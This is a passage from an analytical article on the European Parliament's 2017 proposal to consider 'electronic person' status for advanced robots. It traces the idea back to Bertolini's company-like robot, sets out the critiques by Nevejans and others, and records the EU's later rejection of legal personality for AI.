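The best-known part of the resolution is paragraph 59(f), which asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons", who would themselves have to pay for the damage they cause. Bertolini had suggested something similar to the Legal Affairs Committee in 2014, so RoboLaw is a plausible source. But he wanted robots to have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties, for a different reason than Parliament did, and lawyers had been discussing the idea for years.

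### Bertolini's company-like robot

Bertolini's suggestion takes up less than a page in the part on care robots of the workshop paper in Heusel and colleagues' collection. He expected these robots to do so many things, in so many settings, that nobody could foresee all the effects. The 1985 directive gives producers a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, so the victim of an unforeseeable malfunction might have no claim against the producer.

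For some of these robots, he proposed treating the machine like a company. Somebody would provide it with capital to do its work, take on obligations and pay for damage. Customers would pay the robot a fee. Part of it could go to the owner as a dividend, and the rest could cover damage. People could also trade shares in the robot, and it could carry out certain transactions, such as a sale, if it had express authorisation.

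Bertolini wanted to limit the liability of the people behind a robot, much as shareholders in a company normally risk only the money they put in. He wrote that personhood would serve "merely functional purposes" and would not mean recognising the robot as an autonomous being. He conceded that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

This was Bertolini's view, but it is doubtful that it was also RoboLaw's. Elsewhere in his discussion of liability he cites particular pages of the Guidelines, but for legal personality he cites only a general law dictionary. Leenes and colleagues reuse much of that discussion in their 2017 article, where they consider insurance, liability exemptions and compensation schemes but not legal personality. In another passage they say only that robots may acquire a legal capacity to act "somewhere in the longer term".

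The idea was also older than RoboLaw. According to RoboLaw's summary on CORDIS, legal scholars began asking in the 1980s whether intelligent machines would need a new legal status. In 2012 another EU-funded project, euRobotics, discussed an electronic personality for robots in its suggestion for a green paper (a consultation document) on robotics law. Delvaux could have found the idea there. That would also explain the name, since Bertolini wrote of "legal personhood", not electronic persons.

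### From the workshop paper to the resolution

Delvaux's draft lists the electronic person as the last of six options for the Commission to explore when assessing the effects of a future law. Parliament kept all six in the resolution but reworded several.

| | Workshop paper, 2014 | Draft report, 2016 | Resolution, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which robots | Some care robots | At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots | The same, but "in the long run" |
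| Main reason | Protecting the people behind the robot | The robot's autonomy | The robot's autonomy, stated more cautiously |
| Source of money | Capital from an investor | A fund to which makers, programmers, owners and users could contribute | A similar fund |
| Payments for the robot's work | Split between the owner and compensation | Could go into the fund | Removed |
| Limit on liability | The robot's capital | The fund, for property damage only | Limited liability for contributors, with no stated limit |
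| Robot's legal position | Can take on obligations and make authorised transactions | "Specific rights and obligations" | Responsible for damage it causes |

The most distinctive match is that both Bertolini and Delvaux imagined people paying a robot for its services, with some of the money compensating anyone it harmed. Few people would think of that detail when considering who should pay for an accident. But unlike the recommendations on training surgeons, the two passages share no wording that suggests copying, so the match doesn't prove that Delvaux borrowed the idea.

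Parliament then removed the payments. The cut left a gap in paragraph 59(b), where the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, but no second purpose follows.

Delvaux's reasons were much further from Bertolini's. On Bertolini's reasoning, a fairly simple robot could have legal personality if that helped attract investors, and a very autonomous one could be denied it if insurance worked well enough. Delvaux argued in her recitals that the more autonomous robots became, the more urgent it was to decide whether they should have a legal status. She asked whether they were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or needed a new category. In her 2016 interview with Robohub, she asked, more practically, whether an owner should still be liable for damage done by a smart robot. She suggested an "e-personality" at least for robots that could learn for themselves.

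RoboLaw's members had rejected the argument that robots need a special legal regime because they are autonomous. Parliament moved partway back towards their position by deleting the sentence about the urgency of a legal status and the list of categories, and by adding that for now a human must be responsible. It still asked whether the autonomy of robots called for a new category.

Neither Delvaux nor Parliament included electronic persons among the detailed recommendations in the annex. Parliament was therefore asking the Commission to study the idea, not to create the status.

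### A worked example

To illustrate the draft's limit on liability, suppose a robot with a €100,000 compensation fund causes €150,000 of damage to a shop. Under option (c) of the draft, the shopkeeper could recover only the €100,000 in the fund. The manufacturer, programmer, owner and user would owe nothing more, and the shopkeeper would have to bear the remaining €50,000 or claim it from an insurer.

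The robot then injures a customer, whose losses also come to €150,000. The limit applies only to property damage, so the customer could claim the full amount. But the shopkeeper's claim has emptied the fund, so the money would have to come from whoever else was liable, or from their insurer. If the robot alone were liable, as an electronic person, the customer would have a claim for €150,000 against a robot that had no money left. Delvaux left open whether a human or a company would remain liable alongside the robot.

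Bertolini's version could leave victims worse off. If the robot were a company with €100,000 and no insurance, it would owe the two victims a total of €300,000 and could pay only a third of that. He wrote that the robot should have "sufficient economic resources", but he did not suggest an amount or require insurance as well.

Nobody could do the same calculation for the resolution, because Parliament removed the property-damage limit from option (c) without replacing it. Parliament probably still intended the limit, since option (e) still refers to limits on liability for property damage and paragraph 52 still protects compensation for injury.

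### The case against electronic persons

Nathalie Nevejans argued in detail against electronic personhood in her European Parliament study of the draft, calling it "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She first asked who would act for the robot, since a company can act in law only because human beings represent it. If a person also represented the robot, she argued, the new status would be elaborate but serve no purpose. If nobody did, the law would have to treat a machine with no consciousness, feelings or will as an actor in its own right. She thought this impossible today and probably for a long time to come.

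The first half of this argument is a weak reply to Bertolini. Every company has people behind it, but the company form is useful because it separates their money from the company's, which is what he wanted for robots. Nevejans had a better practical argument, that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively. Bertolini had already conceded part of this.

She also objected to giving robots rights. She asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot could insist on a salary before looking after an elderly person. If so, nobody would have much reason to buy one. Legal personality does not automatically bring such rights, since companies have it but are not entitled to leave. But Delvaux had invited the question by proposing "specific rights" for robots without saying which ones, and by mentioning payments to them. Parliament removed both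 passages, though possibly for reasons unconnected with the study.

Nevejans's last objection was that electronic persons would blur the line between humans and machines and revive Western fears of artificial creatures. She also wanted the future law to avoid the phrase "robots' liability" because it implied that a robot could be liable.

In March 2018, while the Commission was preparing its strategy on artificial intelligence, Nevejans wrote an open letter asking it not to create electronic persons, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). In a call for signatures published by the technology trade show SIDO Lyon (2018), she said the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that more than 150 specialists in robotics, artificial intelligence, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter. UP'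 Magazine put the number at 220.

The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They rejected three models for it: the human being, the company and the trust (in which one person manages property for another). They argued that treating a robot like a human being could conflict with human rights law, and that a company needs people behind it. Nevejans had already made the argument about companies in 2016, so the letter mainly shows how much support she had.

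The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reports that the signatories also thought Parliament had "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they can teach themselves. This criticism challenges the claim about autonomy on which Delvaux had based her case. It weakens Bertolini's proposal much less, because that proposal did not require robots to be especially clever.

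The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a more serious problem for his version in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), which warned that people could use electronic persons to escape liability. A firm might, for instance, give a dangerous job to a robot with little money of its own, collect the profits and leave the victims to sue the robot. Bertolini's dividends would make this easier, because the owner could take money out before an accident.

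Company law can deal with this kind of abuse by requiring a minimum amount of capital, restricting dividends, and in some cases allowing courts to hold the owners liable. Delvaux's proposed public register would also have shown who had contributed to a robot's fund and what limits applied. That would have helped a customer decide whether to deal with the robot, but it would not have helped a pedestrian it hit.

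### Replies and supporters

Delvaux's answer to critics was mainly about timing, since she regarded e-personality as a possible second step. This made the proposal less alarming but did not answer the objection that a robot should never be a legal person.

Bertolini answered that legal personality is a tool a legislature may use when convenient. In his 2020 study for the committee, he again rejected the idea that machines deserve personality because of what they are, but accepted that it might be useful for some applications. The World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017), a commentary published shortly before the vote, contains a similar comparison with companies. Under that proposal, a robot could earn money, pay taxes, own assets and sue or be sued, but the law would still treat it partly as an object because it may have a physical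 body.

The functional argument avoids most of the philosophical objections. But it still needs evidence that a robot with its own capital would do something insurance could not, and Bertolini offered little in 2014. The advantages he mentioned, such as trading shares in a robot, mostly benefit investors, not the people robots injure.

### Other reactions

Many of the first news reports exaggerated what Delvaux had proposed. The Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* (2016), a comment on the draft, calls the text "far more sedate" than reports that the EU might turn robots into electronic persons with rights. The text was a draft report, not a bill, and any decision was years away.

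Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, thought the headlines had drawn attention away from better ideas. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), he called the code of ethics for engineers the most important recommendation. He also welcomed risk assessments in funding applications, tools for tracing a robot's decisions, and the proposed European agency, which would recommend standards. He wrote that many kinds of robot urgently needed standards for safety certification.

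Winfield called electronic personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" and pointed out that the draft's code describes humans, not robots, as the responsible agents. His favourite parts of the draft, such as the code and the agency, drew little from RoboLaw.

Industry had more practical worries. In ITPro's *Should working robots be considered "electronic persons"?*, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, the German engineering association, objected that a legal framework for electronic persons was premature. After the vote, Lois and lawyers at Hogan Lovells wrote that liability mattered less in the short term than the safety rules a robot must meet before it can be sold. They thought badly designed safety rules were potentially the greatest threat to innovation. Bertolini had also wanted detailed safety standards.

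Leenes is not known to have commented on electronic persons or on the resolution as Parliament adopted it. He and his co-authors submitted their article two weeks after the vote but discussed the committee's text. They noted with apparent approval that its model licence for designers required transparency, since users may otherwise have to discover by trial and error what a robot will let them do.

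Leenes and colleagues were more critical of the recital on Asimov's laws, which stated that those laws could not be converted into machine code. They found it unclear whether this claim referred only to Asimov's laws or to legal rules in general. In the latter case, they thought it "unsustainable", because robots will have to follow rules that change over time and differ between countries. For example, a self-driving car built only to drive on the right could not enter the United Kingdom.

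### What happened to the idea

The Commission did not take up the idea of electronic personhood. When it announced its strategy on 25 April 2018, it promised ethical guidelines and guidance on the Product Liability Directive, but did not mention a legal status for robots. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) describes the strategy as a possible "blocking wall" to further discussion at EU level, at least for the time being. The open letter had appeared only weeks earlier and may have contributed to this outcome, but the Commission had never committed itself to the idea.

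Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for artificial intelligence, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed making the systems' operators liable instead. In a separate resolution on intellectual property that day, it also opposed legal personality for AI, partly because of the effect on human creators.

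The EU has not returned to the idea in later legislation. The AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, both from 2024, place duties on the people and companies that make, supply or use AI systems, and neither gives legal personality to a machine.
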